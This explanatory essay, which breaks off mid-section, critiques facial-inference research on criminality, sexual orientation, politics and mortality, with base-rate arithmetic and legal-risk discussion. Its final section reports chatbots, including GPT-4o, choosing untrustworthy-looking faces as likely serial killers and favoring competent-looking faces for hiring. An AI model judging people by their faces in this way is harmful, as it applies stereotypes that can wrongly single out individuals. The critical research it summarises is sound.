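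*Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation From Images of Expressionless Faces* (Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang, 2024) dealt with most of these problems. The researchers photographed 591 people in a laboratory, facing the camera with neutral expressions and their hair pulled back, and without make-up, jewellery or facial hair. They also adjusted the political scores statistically for age, sex and ethnicity. The algorithm's predictions still correlated with the participants' politics at 0.22, and those of human raters at 0.21.

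A correlation of 0.22 is easy to overrate. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the chance of correctly picking the more conservative of two random people is:

½ + arcsin(0.22)/π ≈ 0.57

Guesses based on the laboratory pictures are right about 57% of the time. That is a weak signal, but the controls were good, so it counts against the view that grooming explains everything. The algorithm had almost no advantage over human raters on the same standardised pictures, whereas Wang and Kosinski had claimed a large one for sexual orientation.

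The result makes it more plausible that some signal for sexual orientation would remain in laboratory photographs, but politics is a different trait with different links to the way people live, and a correlation of 0.22 can't be used to calculate how much of an AUC of 0.81 would remain. Even a bare, expressionless face shows weight and the effects of years of sun or smoking, as well as bone structure. Three independent collections of dating photographs have now yielded a signal for sexual orientation, and its existence is no longer in serious doubt. But users chose the pictures in all three collections, so none of them can show that the signal lies in fixed facial anatomy.

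## In what sense are these prediction tasks ill-posed?

A researcher could solve many of the problems described so far by photographing everybody in the same room with the same camera, without make-up and with their heads held still. Some critics think the tasks would still be ill-posed. They are right about a general criminal detector. In the sexual-orientation study, their case is strong against Wang and Kosinski's conclusions about biology but weaker against the more limited claim to predict a label.

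The term "ill-posed" comes from mathematics. In the early twentieth century, Jacques Hadamard called a problem well-posed if it has a solution, the solution is unique, and small changes in the data change it only slightly. Working out the shape of a face from a single photograph fails the second condition because, as Goldenfein points out, many three-dimensional scenes can produce the same flat picture. Critics of physiognomic classification use "ill-posed" more loosely, to mean that the question itself has a flaw that no amount of data or computing power would fix.

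### A best guess always exists

By Hadamard's first two conditions, there is nothing obviously wrong with sorting faces. For any photograph x, the best possible score is:

s(x) = P(label is "criminal", given that the photograph is x)

The best score for a photograph x is the share of photographs like x, from the same source as the training set, that carry the label. This score exists for any label. If a researcher labelled people by tossing a coin, it would be one half for every face. A program with enough examples can usually get close to the best score.

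Nothing, as long as the researcher only wants to know how likely a photograph from this source is to carry this label. In the example of the black and white hats, guessing "criminal" for every black hat really is the best guess, and it is always right within that collection. The trouble starts when someone reads the score as a fact about the person. That can go wrong in three ways:

- The label has no settled meaning, so two careful people could label the same photograph differently without either making a mistake.
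- The label has a clear meaning but stands for something else, as an arrest record stands for having committed a crime.
- The conclusion goes beyond anything that a link between faces and labels could show, such as a claim about what causes a trait.

### Five photographs of one person

Bowyer and colleagues use a thought experiment to show that "criminal" has no settled meaning. They imagine five photographs of the same person. In A, the person has never thought of committing a crime. In B, they have imagined the perfect crime and decided to commit it. C shows them after the crime, while life is still going well, D shows them serving a sentence, and E shows them after their release. Before training a model, a developer has to decide whether to label the person "criminal" in each photograph.

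| Photographs labelled "criminal" | What the developer has to believe |
|---|---|
| A to E | The person was born a criminal, and the face shows it |
| B to E | Deciding to commit a crime changes the face |
| C to E | Committing the crime changes the face |
| D and E | Being convicted changes the face |
| D only | Conviction changes the face, and release changes it back |

Bowyer and colleagues know of nobody who argues that crime or conviction changes the face, and they regard the idea of the born criminal as discredited. They conclude that no rational set of labels exists and that a general criminal detector is therefore impossible.

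The argument is most convincing for photographs taken close together. Suppose a friend took photograph B the evening before the crime and photograph C the morning after, and the two look alike. Any program will give them nearly the same score. If the correct labels differ, the program must get one of them wrong, however many faces it trained on. So unless the crime left an injury, a photograph can't show whether somebody has already committed it.

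But the thought experiment leaves out the possibility that something else affects both the face and the label. A face can then help to predict the label without crime changing the face or the face revealing a person's destiny. Sex is the obvious example, since nearly all of Hashemi and Hall's mugshots showed men. A developer could define the label as "a court will convict this person at some point in their life", which gives all five photographs the same label without assuming that anyone is born a criminal. A program that guessed "yes" more often for men would then beat chance.

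Poverty can affect a person's skin and teeth and also raise their chance of arrest. A man who gets into fights may have a broken nose. Bowyer and colleagues mention fetal alcohol spectrum disorders, which can cause both unusual facial features and antisocial behaviour, although they add that the vast majority of criminals don't have these disorders.

Weak correlations between faces and criminal records therefore almost certainly exist, and the thought experiment doesn't rule them out. But they aren't enough to make a criminal detector work. A program that flags men with broken noses detects the injury, and most of those men may never have committed a serious crime.

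Bowyer and colleagues suggest that researchers who reject their argument try a more convincing experiment, using pairs of identical twins in which only one twin has a criminal record. The design is good, but a success would be hard to reconcile with Lombroso's view that criminality is inborn. Identical twins start life with almost the same genes, so a program that could pick out the convicted twin would probably be relying on something that had happened to only one of them, such as an injury or years in prison.

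### Laws, arrests and convictions

The meaning of "criminal" also depends on where and when a person lives. When Bowyer and colleagues wrote their paper in 2020, about fifteen American states had decriminalised recreational marijuana, but federal law still banned it. A developer would have to choose between state and federal law, and decide what to do with photographs that predate a change in the law. Serious offences raise the same problem. Some states have "stand your ground" laws, which allow people to kill in self-defence without first trying to retreat. American states made marital rape a crime at different times between the mid-1970s and the mid-1990s.

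The developer could give the label a settled meaning by narrowing it to, for example, burglary convictions in Ohio in 2019. Many good labels depend on the law, such as whether someone holds a driving licence. But narrowing the label would abandon the original claim, which was about a type of person. A man who uses marijuana legally in one state could be convicted for using it in another, even though his face hasn't changed.

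Even the narrower label records whether a person was convicted, which is different from whether they committed a crime. An arrest is a decision by the police, and a conviction is a decision by a court. Police arrested Rosa Parks and Martin Luther King Jr. for peaceful protests against unjust laws, and their mugshots are easy to find online. Bowyer and colleagues illustrate the idea of a criminality detector with a photograph of Thomas Doswell, whom DNA evidence freed after he had spent 19 years in prison for a crime he did not commit.

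Even a guilty plea does not prove that a convicted person committed the crime. About 95 percent of American convictions come from plea deals, in which the defendant agrees to plead guilty, usually in return for a lighter sentence. Bowyer and colleagues cite figures showing that 15 percent of exonerees, people who were convicted and later cleared by evidence, had pleaded guilty. Among those cleared of drug crimes, the share was 66 percent. These figures cover only exonerees, so they don't measure how many convicts are innocent. Labelling an offender "non-criminal" may well be a more common error than labelling an innocent person "criminal", because many crimes never lead to an arrest and researchers can't verify that everyone in a "non-criminal" set has never committed one.

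Random errors of this kind would only make a classifier look worse, but errors related to appearance can create a signal where none exists, as biased verdicts may have done in Royer's study. Suppose 20 percent of men have crooked noses, and 10 percent of men commit burglary, regardless of nose shape. The police find crooked noses suspicious, so they catch 60 percent of the burglars who have them and only 30 percent of the other burglars. Courts convict everyone the police catch and nobody else.

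| | Crooked nose | Straight nose |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all men | 20% | 80% |
| Share who commit burglary | 10% | 10% |
| Share with a conviction | 6% | 3% |

A third of the convicted men now have crooked noses, compared with 19.5 percent of the men without convictions. Take one man from each group, guess that the one with the crooked nose is the convict, and toss a coin if their noses are alike. By the same formula as for eyeshadow, the chance of being right is:

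½ + (0.333 − 0.195)/2 ≈ 0.57

The same rule is right exactly half the time when used to tell burglars from non-burglars. Collecting more photographs would only make the 57 percent estimate more precise.

These prediction tasks lack construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is said to measure. Mel Andrews, Andrew Smart and Abeba Birhane argue in *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* that none of the studies they examined had established it. Their clearest example is a study by Kabir and colleagues, who sorted faces into "normal", "drug addicted", "autistic" and "criminal" with 89.5 percent accuracy. Kabir and colleagues gathered the pictures from the web and did not explain how they had labelled them.

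Andrews and colleagues think the labels were probably the search terms used to find the images. An image search for "autistic person" mostly returns pictures of people with Down syndrome or other chromosomal disorders, and everyone in the study's sample pictures of autism appeared to have such a disorder. They write that autism itself has no known effect on the shape of the face. If they are right about the labels, the classifier learned to recognise chromosomal disorders rather than autism.

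### What a dating profile records

"Sexual orientation" can mean whom a person is attracted to, whom they have sex with, or what they call themselves. Gelman and colleagues cite research showing that desire, behaviour and identity do not reliably predict one another. Sandelson, an anthropologist writing for a London School of Economics blog, adds that HIV researchers have found many men who have sex with men but identify as straight, and that attraction often shifts over a person's life.

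The dating-site label records the sex of the partner a user said they were looking for. Wang and Kosinski assumed that users had little reason to misrepresent this. Sandelson identifies as bisexual and queer but has listed herself as gay or straight on dating sites, sometimes to find particular matches and sometimes because of prejudice against bisexual people. Although she wasn't trying to deceive anyone, Wang and Kosinski's method would have labelled her differently depending on which profile they found.

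How much does this matter? Suppose that a fraction a of the people labelled gay are really straight, that a fraction b of those labelled straight are really gay, and that the mistakes have nothing to do with how people look. Then:

measured AUC − ½ = (1 − a − b) × (true AUC − ½)

If both fractions were 5 percent, the measured AUC of 0.81 for men would correspond to a true AUC of about 0.84. With random mislabelling, Wang and Kosinski would have slightly underrated their classifier, so critics can't use it to dismiss the result.

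The formula fails if the mislabelled people look different from the rest, which is likely for people who hide their orientation. A gay man who is keeping it secret would probably appear on a dating site as a straight man, if he appeared at all, and he has good reason to avoid styles that others read as gay. Gelman and colleagues note that the gay users in the study identified as gay and wanted others to know it. Wang and Kosinski's privacy warning matters most for people who do not want others to know, but the study did not test how well the classifier works on them.

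The label also allows only two answers. Wang and Kosinski left bisexual people out, but a classifier trained on the remaining groups will still wrongly label a bisexual woman as either gay or straight. Gelman and colleagues cite a review suggesting that bisexuality may be the most common form of homosexuality among women. They accept that a two-way label simplifies the modelling and mainly ask researchers to point out the simplification when discussing their results.

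A dating-site user's stated preference is a far better label for sexual orientation than a mugshot is for criminality, because it comes from the person concerned rather than from the police or a court. It supports a claim about white American dating-site users who were openly looking for men or for women. A claim about sexual orientation in general also requires evidence that stated preference matches attraction or behaviour, and that people who don't advertise their orientation look like those who do.

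### Measuring a social signal without the society

Gelman and colleagues think the binary label reflects a wider mistake, which they call the fallacy of decontextualized measurement. This is the belief that science always works through crisp distinctions, such as the result of a litmus test or a throat swab for streptococcus. In studies of gaydar, they write, researchers turned a matter of degree into a yes-or-no question, used sets of faces in which half belonged to gay people, and removed the social setting. All three steps make an experiment look objective but make its results harder to apply outside the laboratory.

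Gelman and colleagues give the example of an experiment with cropped greyscale faces, which Tabak and Zayas published in 2012. Twenty-four students judged 400 faces and were right 60 percent of the time. Tabak and Zayas had removed the hair and ears from every picture and thought they were studying how people process the features of a face. Gelman and colleagues reply that the pictures still showed smiles and the expressions around the eyes, and that these are social signals too.

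They also object that "gaydar" originally meant gay people's ability to find one another while staying inconspicuous to everyone else. It drew on voice, dress, posture, conversation and place. If people choose to send much of the signal, it will change as their reasons for sending it change. Gelman and colleagues compare two American figure skaters, Johnny Weir in the late 2000s and Adam Rippon a decade later, and find Rippon's style much less guarded. A classifier trained on one decade's pictures could therefore fail on the next decade's, even if every label in both sets was correct.

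This criticism is a little unfair to the experiments. Every laboratory study removes some context, as Gelman and colleagues admit, and it was journalists who used the word "gaydar", which neither Wang and Kosinski nor Tabak and Zayas used in the text of their papers. Gelman and colleagues say they find the studies' results interesting and do not reject them. Their main objection is to drawing a general conclusion about gay and straight people from a difference between two sets of pictures.

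To make that step less tempting, they sensibly suggest running the same program on many other pairs of groups, such as baseball and football players, English and French people, or the users of two different dating sites for straight people. If it separated baseball players from football players about as well as it separated gay from straight men, few people would explain the result by prenatal hormones.

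### Can the data do without a theory?

Andrews and colleagues trace the overconfident conclusions to what they call the theory-free ideal, the belief that a researcher can learn from data without assuming anything about the subject. Galton held a version of this belief and recommended gathering facts without any theory that might prejudice the observer. Goldenfein describes the modern version as "computational empiricism", in which researchers rely on correlations that no theory explains and treat computation as the only way to learn the full truth about a person.

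According to Andrews and colleagues, theory is always involved, because somebody chose the categories, the photographs and the labels. In this kind of machine learning, the program learns to reproduce the labels, so it predicts the labeller's judgement. Andrews and colleagues cite a personality study by Kachur and colleagues, who said that their neural network had got around the unreliability of human raters, although they had trained it on questionnaires in which participants rated their own personalities.

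They also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorems. Roughly speaking, these prove that if you average over every possible way of attaching labels to faces, no learning method does better than any other on faces it hasn't seen. A method that works must therefore rely on assumptions that suit the problem. But those assumptions can be very weak. A classifier can start from the assumption that similar faces tend to have similar labels, which involves no theory of crime.

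Their argument about interpretation is much better. Many explanations fit the same pattern, they argue, and high accuracy does not favour any one of them. They do not dispute that the classifiers were accurate or that the patterns were real. Almost any set of data contains patterns, they write, and it takes hard work to produce one that doesn't. In ancient times, the physician Galen made a similar complaint when he criticised physiognomists for linking a hairy chest with a hot temper without giving a cause. Lichtenberg joked about the claim that a flat nose means a man enjoys other people's misfortunes, asking whether he would start to enjoy them if somebody pressed his nose flat.

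Andrews and colleagues apply this even to Kosinski's carefully controlled laboratory study of political views. The study's heat maps showed that the predictions depended mainly on the slant of the eyebrows, the nostrils, the outer lip and the edge of the jaw. These areas also change most when a person tips their head forward, so the liberals may simply have been holding their chins slightly lower. Kosinski and his co-authors had told participants to keep their chins at a right angle to their bodies, but Andrews and colleagues doubt that the average 19-year-old can do this precisely. They recommend a bite bar, which people grip with their teeth to keep their heads still.

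A small difference in head tilt could easily produce a correlation as low as 0.22. But Andrews and colleagues inferred the tilt from heat maps and averaged faces instead of measuring it, and head angle was a weak cue when Leuner and Dawei Wang measured it in dating photographs. Tilt and a real difference in jaws both fit the data, and choosing between them would take new measurements rather than a more accurate classifier.

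They go too far, however, when they write that only evidence of a biological mechanism could support a biological conclusion. Epidemiologists showed that smoking causes lung cancer largely from statistics, well before anyone understood the mechanism in detail. They did this by following smokers for years, comparing heavy smokers with light ones, and checking what happened to people who quit. Wang and Kosinski had one set of dating photographs and a theory about hormone levels in the womb, which nobody had measured.

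### The reply that prediction needs no theory

A defender could accept all of this and answer that a prediction doesn't need an explanation. In 2008 Chris Anderson of *Wired* announced the "end of theory". *The Nooscope manifested* calls this idea a logical fallacy. According to the paper, Anderson reasoned that if correlation is enough to run Google's advertising business, it must be enough for scientific discovery too.

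Anderson was right about advertising. An advertiser wants to know who will click, and the label records who clicked. Tomorrow's users are much like today's, and if the predictions go wrong, the company finds out within days. Leuner is similarly modest about sexual orientation, writing that nobody knows how people or machines predict it from faces. There is nothing wrong with reporting a prediction while admitting that nobody knows how it works.

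The reply doesn't work for criminality because the police want to know who will commit a crime, but the labels record whom they arrested or whom a court convicted. Mistakes might also go unnoticed. If officers used the crooked-nose classifier to decide whom to investigate, they would catch more of the burglars with crooked noses, and the new convictions would seem to confirm its predictions.

Saying that prediction needs no explanation doesn't justify the conclusions of the best-known papers either, because those conclusions went beyond prediction to claims about people and causes. Wu and Zhang wrote that they had shown the validity of inferring criminality from faces, and Wang and Kosinski wrote that their findings advanced the understanding of the origins of sexual orientation.

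Andrews and colleagues go further and argue that anybody who acts on a model's output has accepted a causal explanation of it. That is too strong, since a person who takes an umbrella when the barometer falls doesn't believe that barometers cause rain. Their example of a bank is more persuasive. Suppose a lending program recommends rejecting a disproportionate number of Black applicants, and the bank does so. The bank is then treating the pattern as a fact about the applicants, although its own past refusals may have produced it by affecting Black applicants' finances.

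### A better-posed task: predicting death

Predicting death from a face is a much better-posed task than predicting crime, though it sounds even more like fortune-telling. In November 2026 Indra Heckenbach, Morten Scheibye-Knudsen and colleagues at the University of Copenhagen published a study of this task in *Nature Communications*. *Face-gazing AI outperforms standard means of predicting mortality* (Pearson, 2026) reports that they trained neural networks on photographs of more than 27,000 patients from Danish emergency departments and predicted who would die within 3 days and within 30 days. *丹麦最新研究：只靠一张面部照片，AI就有望帮患者预测死亡风险* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, puts the number of photographs at nearly 28,000 and explains that staff sometimes photograph patients to avoid mixing them up.

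Death has a settled meaning and a date, and it is the outcome the doctors want to predict, not a proxy for it. The admission photograph plays no part in deciding whether a patient has died, whereas a suspicious-looking face can help to get a man arrested. The main conclusion is also modest, because it concerns which patients are at higher risk and makes no claim about their character or how they were born.

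The face scores predicted deaths better than the standard risk scores, which use vital signs, blood tests and the urgency that staff assign to each case. Scheibye-Knudsen said they were 34 percent better than the hospital's early-warning score at predicting early deaths. Among patients the standard method had rated low-risk, the network identified some whose risk of dying was more than 13 times higher. IT之家 reports that the network relied mainly on the areas around the eyes, nose and mouth, and on skin colour.

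A result like this is plausible because illness visibly changes a face, and experienced doctors notice when a patient looks ill. Harvard Gazette's *predicting cancer outcomes with a selfie* (2026) reports similar evidence for cancer. Researchers used a program to estimate the ages of more than 24,000 cancer patients from their faces, and those who looked at least ten years older than they were had significantly worse outcomes. Smoking or a hard life may explain some of that difference, but a doctor can use apparent age to estimate a patient's chances whatever the cause.

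A better-posed task can still produce a misleading result. If staff tended to photograph the sickest patients lying down, for example, the network could have learned to base its predictions on the pillow, which would add nothing to what the doctors already knew. The Copenhagen researchers also tested their model on Wikipedia photographs of dead celebrities, which is a useful check because those pictures didn't come from a hospital.

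Nobody has yet shown that patients do better when their doctors can see the score. The study was observational, meaning the researchers analysed records of patients whom doctors had treated without seeing it. Pearson reports that the researchers want prospective studies, which follow new patients from the start, and intend the score to be used alongside vital signs and laboratory tests.

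## How often would such a classifier be wrong if it were used on the public?

Most of the people such a classifier flagged would not belong to the target group. By Wu and Zhang's own figures, about 96 of every 100 men their classifier flagged as criminals would be innocent. For Wang and Kosinski's classifier, working from one photograph per man, a reasonable estimate is that 87 of every 100 men flagged as gay would be straight. The published scores look much better partly because the target group made up 39 percent of the test photographs in the first study and half in the second, far more than its share of the public.

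### Bayes' rule and 10,000 Chinese men

A man whom the classifier has flagged needs to know its positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who really belong to the target group. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, gives this value from the base rate, the share of the group that the classifier detects and the share of everybody else that it flags by mistake. In words, divide the correct flags by all the flags. In symbols, with C for criminal, N for non-criminal and + for a flag:

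P(C | +) = P(+ | C) × P(C) / [P(+ | C) × P(C) + P(+ | N) × P(N)]

Wu and Zhang did this calculation in their reply to critics. They used a detection rate of 0.89, a false-alarm rate of 0.07 and a base rate of 0.36 percent, which they gave as China's crime rate. Among 10,000 men:

| | Criminals | Non-criminals |
|---|---|---|
| Men in the group | 36 | 9,964 |
| Flagged | 32 | 697 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 9,267 |

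Only 32 of the 729 flagged men, or 4.39 percent, are criminals. Wu and Zhang hoped this would put their critics "at ease", because journalists had taken the 89 percent figure to mean that a flagged man was almost certainly a criminal. They were right about the journalists' mistake, but the result is not reassuring, because a police force that ran the program on a million men would flag about 70,000 innocent ones.

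The calculation uses 0.89 as the detection rate, but that figure appears to be the network's overall accuracy. With a false-alarm rate of 7 percent and a test set in which 39 percent of the faces were of criminals, an accuracy of 89.5 percent implies a detection rate of about 84 percent. Correcting this hardly changes the answer, which becomes 4.2 percent.

The base rate matters much more. A crime rate usually counts the offences recorded in a year per head of population, including children. The share of men who have ever broken the law must be considerably higher. If it were 5 percent, the same formula would give a positive predictive value of 40 percent.

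The error rates, by contrast, are probably too low, because they come from two photo collections that differed in more than criminality. Bowyer and colleagues' deliberately confounded classifier flagged 63 percent of the faces in a third database. At worst, a classifier that had learned only to distinguish the two collections would flag criminals and non-criminals equally often in new photographs. The positive predictive value would then equal the base rate, so a flagged person would be no more likely to be a criminal than an unflagged one. The 4.39 percent figure therefore illustrates Bayes' rule but doesn't reliably predict how the classifier would perform on the public.

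### Turning an AUC into a number of mistakes

An AUC covers every possible cut-off, the score above which a classifier flags someone, so counting mistakes requires choosing one. Suppose that gay and straight men's scores follow bell curves of equal width, with averages d standard deviations apart. A cut-off halfway between the averages then classifies the same share of each group correctly. For Wang and Kosinski's single-photograph AUC of 0.81:

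0.81 = Φ(d/√2), so d ≈ 1.24

share of each group classified correctly = Φ(d/2) ≈ 0.73

In a group of 10,000 men, of whom 5 percent are gay, the classifier would flag 366 of the 500 gay men and miss 134. It would also flag 2,540 of the 9,500 straight men, so only about 13 percent of the men it flagged would be gay. Using five photographs per man raises the AUC to 0.91 and the share classified correctly to 83 percent. The classifier would then flag 414 gay men and about 1,630 straight men, so about 20 percent of those flagged would be gay.

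GLAAD and the Human Rights Campaign, two American LGBTQ advocacy groups, attempted a similar calculation. According to MambaOnline's *Tech gone bad*, they said that 81 percent accuracy meant the program could identify straight men as gay "nearly 20% of the time". They had misread the AUC, but the true figure at the halfway cut-off is even higher, at 27 percent.

Gelman and colleagues imagine a far better classifier, one that is correct for 90 percent of gay people and 90 percent of straight people. If 4 percent of the population is gay, 27 percent of the people it labels gay would be gay. Even if it detected every gay person, it would have to classify 96 percent of straight people correctly for half of its "gay" labels to be right. People do no better by eye. If 5 percent of people are gay, a judgement of "gay" made with the 65 percent accuracy typical of laboratory studies has a 9 percent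 chance of being right, according to *how accurate is your gaydar* (2011), a post on Andrew Gelman's blog.

The classifier's output can make the problem worse, because it looks like a probability. A program trained on equal numbers of gay and straight men gives each face a score that is correct only if half of all men are gay. Suppose it gives a man 80 percent, which is odds of 4 to 1. At a base rate of 5 percent, the correct odds are:

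4 × (0.05/0.95) ≈ 0.21, or a probability of about 17 percent

Anyone who knows the base rate can make this adjustment, as Gelman and colleagues point out, but an official who sees "80%" on a screen may not make it.

### Ranking 1,000 men

The cut-off does not have to be halfway. Kosinski and Wang illustrate this with 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, and a classifier with an AUC of 0.91 that ranks the men from most to least likely to be gay. The table compares their counts with those expected under the bell-curve assumption.

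| Men at the top of the ranking | Gay men among them, Kosinski and Wang | Bell-curve estimate, AUC 0.91 | Bell-curve estimate, AUC 0.81 | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 0.7 |
| 30 | 23 | 22 | 14 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 47 | 44 | 30 | 7 |

The estimates for an AUC of 0.91 are close to Kosinski and Wang's counts, so the bell-curve assumption seems reasonable. They also support the point that a short list can be mostly right. Some false flags on the longest list are unavoidable, since even a perfect classifier would name 30 straight men if it had to name 100. But the AUC of 0.91 requires five pictures of each man. With one picture, about four of the top ten would be straight.

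The short list is accurate because it includes only the ten highest-scoring men. Nine of them are gay, but the list misses the other 61 gay men. Lowering the cut-off finds more of them, but it also flags more straight men because the two groups' scores overlap. Scientific American's *The Media’s Coverage of AI is Bogus* makes the same point about trying to detect more than two thirds of the gay men. Among the 10,000 men in the earlier example, a one-photograph classifier set to catch 90 percent of the gay men would also flag about 4,900 straight men, more than half of them. Moving the cut-off can't reduce both kinds of mistake at once, so reducing both takes a better classifier or more information about each man.

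Kosinski and Wang describe their classifier as about as accurate as a mammogram, whose accuracy they put at 85 percent. But a doctor can check a suspicious mammogram with a biopsy, whereas no laboratory test can show that the classifier has wrongly labelled a straight man as gay.

### Why accuracy would fall outside the test set

All these counts assume that the classifier works as well on the public as it did on white American dating-site users, and it probably wouldn't. *Your lallies look like darts, and you’ve got nanti carts* (2018), another post on Gelman's blog, says such programs can find subtle links in their training data but "do not extrapolate well". A classifier may miss gay men who avoid the styles it has learned to recognise, and it may also flag more straight people. Gelman and colleagues mention metrosexual men and working-class Midwestern women, whom others sometimes mistake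 for gay.

Nobody can say how large the drop would be, because no representative collection of photographs of gay or straight people exists. In a news report in the AI Incident Database, the privacy researcher Clare Garvie said that none of Wang and Kosinski's tests resembled a scan of people "in the wild". Dawei Wang's replication, which had an AUC of 0.64 for men, gives some idea of how large the drop could be. At the halfway cut-off and a base rate of 5 percent, about 7 percent of its flags would be correct, compared with 5 percent if men were chosen at random.

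A cut-off chosen on one set of photographs can also give different error rates on another. If different lighting raised every man's score by half a standard deviation, the AUC would stay the same, but the one-photograph classifier would flag 45 percent of straight men instead of 27 percent.

### Who would bear the mistakes

The obvious victims of a criminality classifier are the innocent men it flags, and they would probably not be a random selection. If social class helped Wu and Zhang's program, as they accept it may have, the program would wrongly flag a disproportionate number of poorer men.

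A correct flag for sexual orientation can do as much harm as a false one. Same-sex relations are illegal in 65 countries, according to *Homosexuality is now illegal in 65 nations; total once was 90* (Stewart, 2026). *Pride Month*, by the international LGBTI federation ILGA World, gave the same total for May 2026 and reported that the number had risen in 2025 for the first time in almost a decade. Niger adopted a ban in June, and in November a London court that hears final appeals from Trinidad and Tobago struck down the ban there (ABC News, *Top UK appeals court rules gay sex not a crime*, 2026), so the two changes cancel out.

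Enforcement of laws against same-sex acts varies widely. Trinidad and Tobago had not enforced its law in recent years, whereas Senegal recently tightened its own, and a wave of arrests and violence followed. Seven countries prescribe the death penalty, and the law is unclear in five more, according to GCN's *Number of countries criminalising same-sex acts grew for first time*. Kosinski and Wang doubt that privacy laws can stop hackers or foreign intelligence services, and think gay people's safety depends on human rights and tolerance instead, though this is little help to gay men in Senegal now.

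### Would a working classifier be worse than a broken one?

GLAAD and HRC called the study both "junk science" and dangerous. These criticisms are compatible because the groups feared that brutal regimes would use such technology whether or not it was accurate, according to IFLScience's *lgbtq groups condemn dangerous and flawed facial recognition*. HRC, quoted in SBS's *LGBT+ groups call out study that says sexual orientation can be detected*, described regimes persecuting people "they believed to be gay", which would include many straight people.

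Kosinski and Wang replied that the groups were putting gay people at risk by dismissing a real threat. If the findings were wrong, they said in San Jose Inside's *Controversial Study Links Facial Features to Sexual Orientation*, "we merely raised a false alarm".

Suppose the police flag 2,906 of the 10,000 men, the number that the one-photograph classifier flags at the halfway cut-off. A classifier that chose at random would flag about 145 gay men and 2,761 straight men. The one-photograph classifier would flag 366 gay men and 2,540 straight men. Its greater accuracy makes it clearly worse for gay men, but in both cases most of the men in danger are straight.

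The harm then depends largely on what the police do with a flag. If they search the phones of everyone on the list, the gay men on it are more likely to have messages or photographs that can convict them, so a classifier that works does more harm than one that doesn't. Yale Journal of Law & Technology's *The Technological “Gaydar”* raises the risk that a court accepts the flag itself as proof. A straight man who is flagged would then have almost no way to defend himself, and accuracy would make little difference to the total number of victims. Quartz's *Do our faces show the world clues to our sexuality?* goes further and argues that accuracy doesn't matter at all once an autocrat likes the idea.

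Kosinski and Wang are right that a high error rate among the general public gives gay people little protection, because the police don't have to scan everybody. If they photographed the men entering a bar and half of those men were gay, about 73 percent of the one-photograph classifier's flags would be correct, provided it worked as well on those pictures. The police could also arrest only the men the classifier ranked as most likely to be gay.

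Wang and Kosinski are wrong that a mistaken study would "merely" have raised a false alarm. An official who reads that a computer can detect gay men with 91 percent accuracy may buy a program that can't, and the men it flags will face the consequences.

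## Do general-purpose AI models also judge people by their faces?

General-purpose models do judge people by their faces, at least when a question makes them choose between two strangers. In tests published in 2026, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic judged the same faces competent that people usually do, and recommended hiring those people. OpenAI's GPT-4o also relied on faces when researchers asked it who was more likely to be a serial killer. A model can absorb shared human impressions from the pictures and text of the web, so it can make these judgments without anyone building a criminality classifier.

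### How a model picks up first impressions

Current chatbots use vision-language models, which handle both images and text. The best evidence about how these models learn to form impressions from faces comes from CLIP, an older and simpler design that OpenAI introduced in 2021 and that many later systems use as a component.

A CLIP model has one part that turns a picture into a list of numbers and another that turns text into a list of the same length. Training adjusts both parts until each picture's list is close to the list for its own caption and far from the lists for other captions. If people on the web tend to write "friendly" under some kinds of face and "creepy" under others, the lists for those faces will end up close to the lists for those words, whatever the people in the pictures are really like.

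Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, tested 43 CLIP models on 1,004 computer-generated faces. At least 30 people had already rated each face on 34 attributes, from hair colour to trustworthiness. To get a model's rating, Wolfe and colleagues compared each picture with two opposite descriptions. For outgoingness, the score was:

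score = cos(picture, "a photo of someone who is outgoing") − cos(picture, "a photo of someone who is shy")

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Wolfe and colleagues then measured how well each model's ranking of the faces matched the human ranking, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order. These are the averages for models that learned from three sizes of dataset:

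| Attribute | 80 million pictures | 407 million | 2.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Gay | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Smart | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Trustworthy | −0.06 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

The more consistently people rated an attribute, the better the models matched their ratings. The correlation across the 34 attributes was between 0.72 and 0.76, depending on the model family. The amount of training data also mattered, but the number of weights made no detectable difference. These results are what one would expect if the models were learning a habit of the people who write captions.

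Wolfe and colleagues write that impressions of trustworthiness and sexuality emerge only in models trained on the largest dataset. Their figures support this for trustworthiness, but even models trained on the smallest dataset moderately matched people's guesses about who was gay. These figures measure how closely the models match human raters, not how accurate they are, because the faces don't belong to real people.

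### From competent faces to murder suspects

*Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* (Lehr, Lothe and Banaji, 2026) reports 13 experiments on four chatbot models, with nearly 8,000 trials. The experiments used computer-generated faces that Todorov's group had designed to look more or less competent or trustworthy. In each trial, the researchers showed a model two versions of a face and asked it to choose one. The versions were two, four or six standard deviations apart on the relevant features, so some pairs looked very different and others nearly the same.

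Given pairs of faces, GPT-4o chose the one that people would call more competent 88 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It did so for 98 percent of the most different pairs and 70 percent of the most similar. For trustworthiness, it chose the face people would favor in 97 percent of the most different pairs but only 53 percent of the most similar, which is no better than guessing.

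Lehr and colleagues then asked GPT-4o which of two people was more likely to be a serial killer, to be arrested for human trafficking or to run a Ponzi scheme. It chose the less trustworthy-looking face in 69 percent of trials, and in 91 percent when the faces differed most in apparent trustworthiness. They had tested a larger set of questions beforehand and dropped the ones GPT-4o would not answer, so the results do not show how often it would refuse a question about crime.

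Only GPT-4o was asked the crime questions, but all four models were asked to make three decisions that reward someone: whom to hire as a university president, whose start-up to invest in, and who should manage a retirement portfolio. The table gives the share of trials in which each model chose the more competent-looking face.

| Model | "Who is more competent?" | Hiring and investment decisions |
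|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 75% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 96% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89% | 89% |

Lehr and colleagues report the effects as odds ratios. On the hiring and investment decisions, GPT-5 chose the expected face with odds of about 33 to 1, compared with 3 to 1 for GPT-4o:

(0.9704/0.0296) / (0.7519/0.2481) ≈ 10.8

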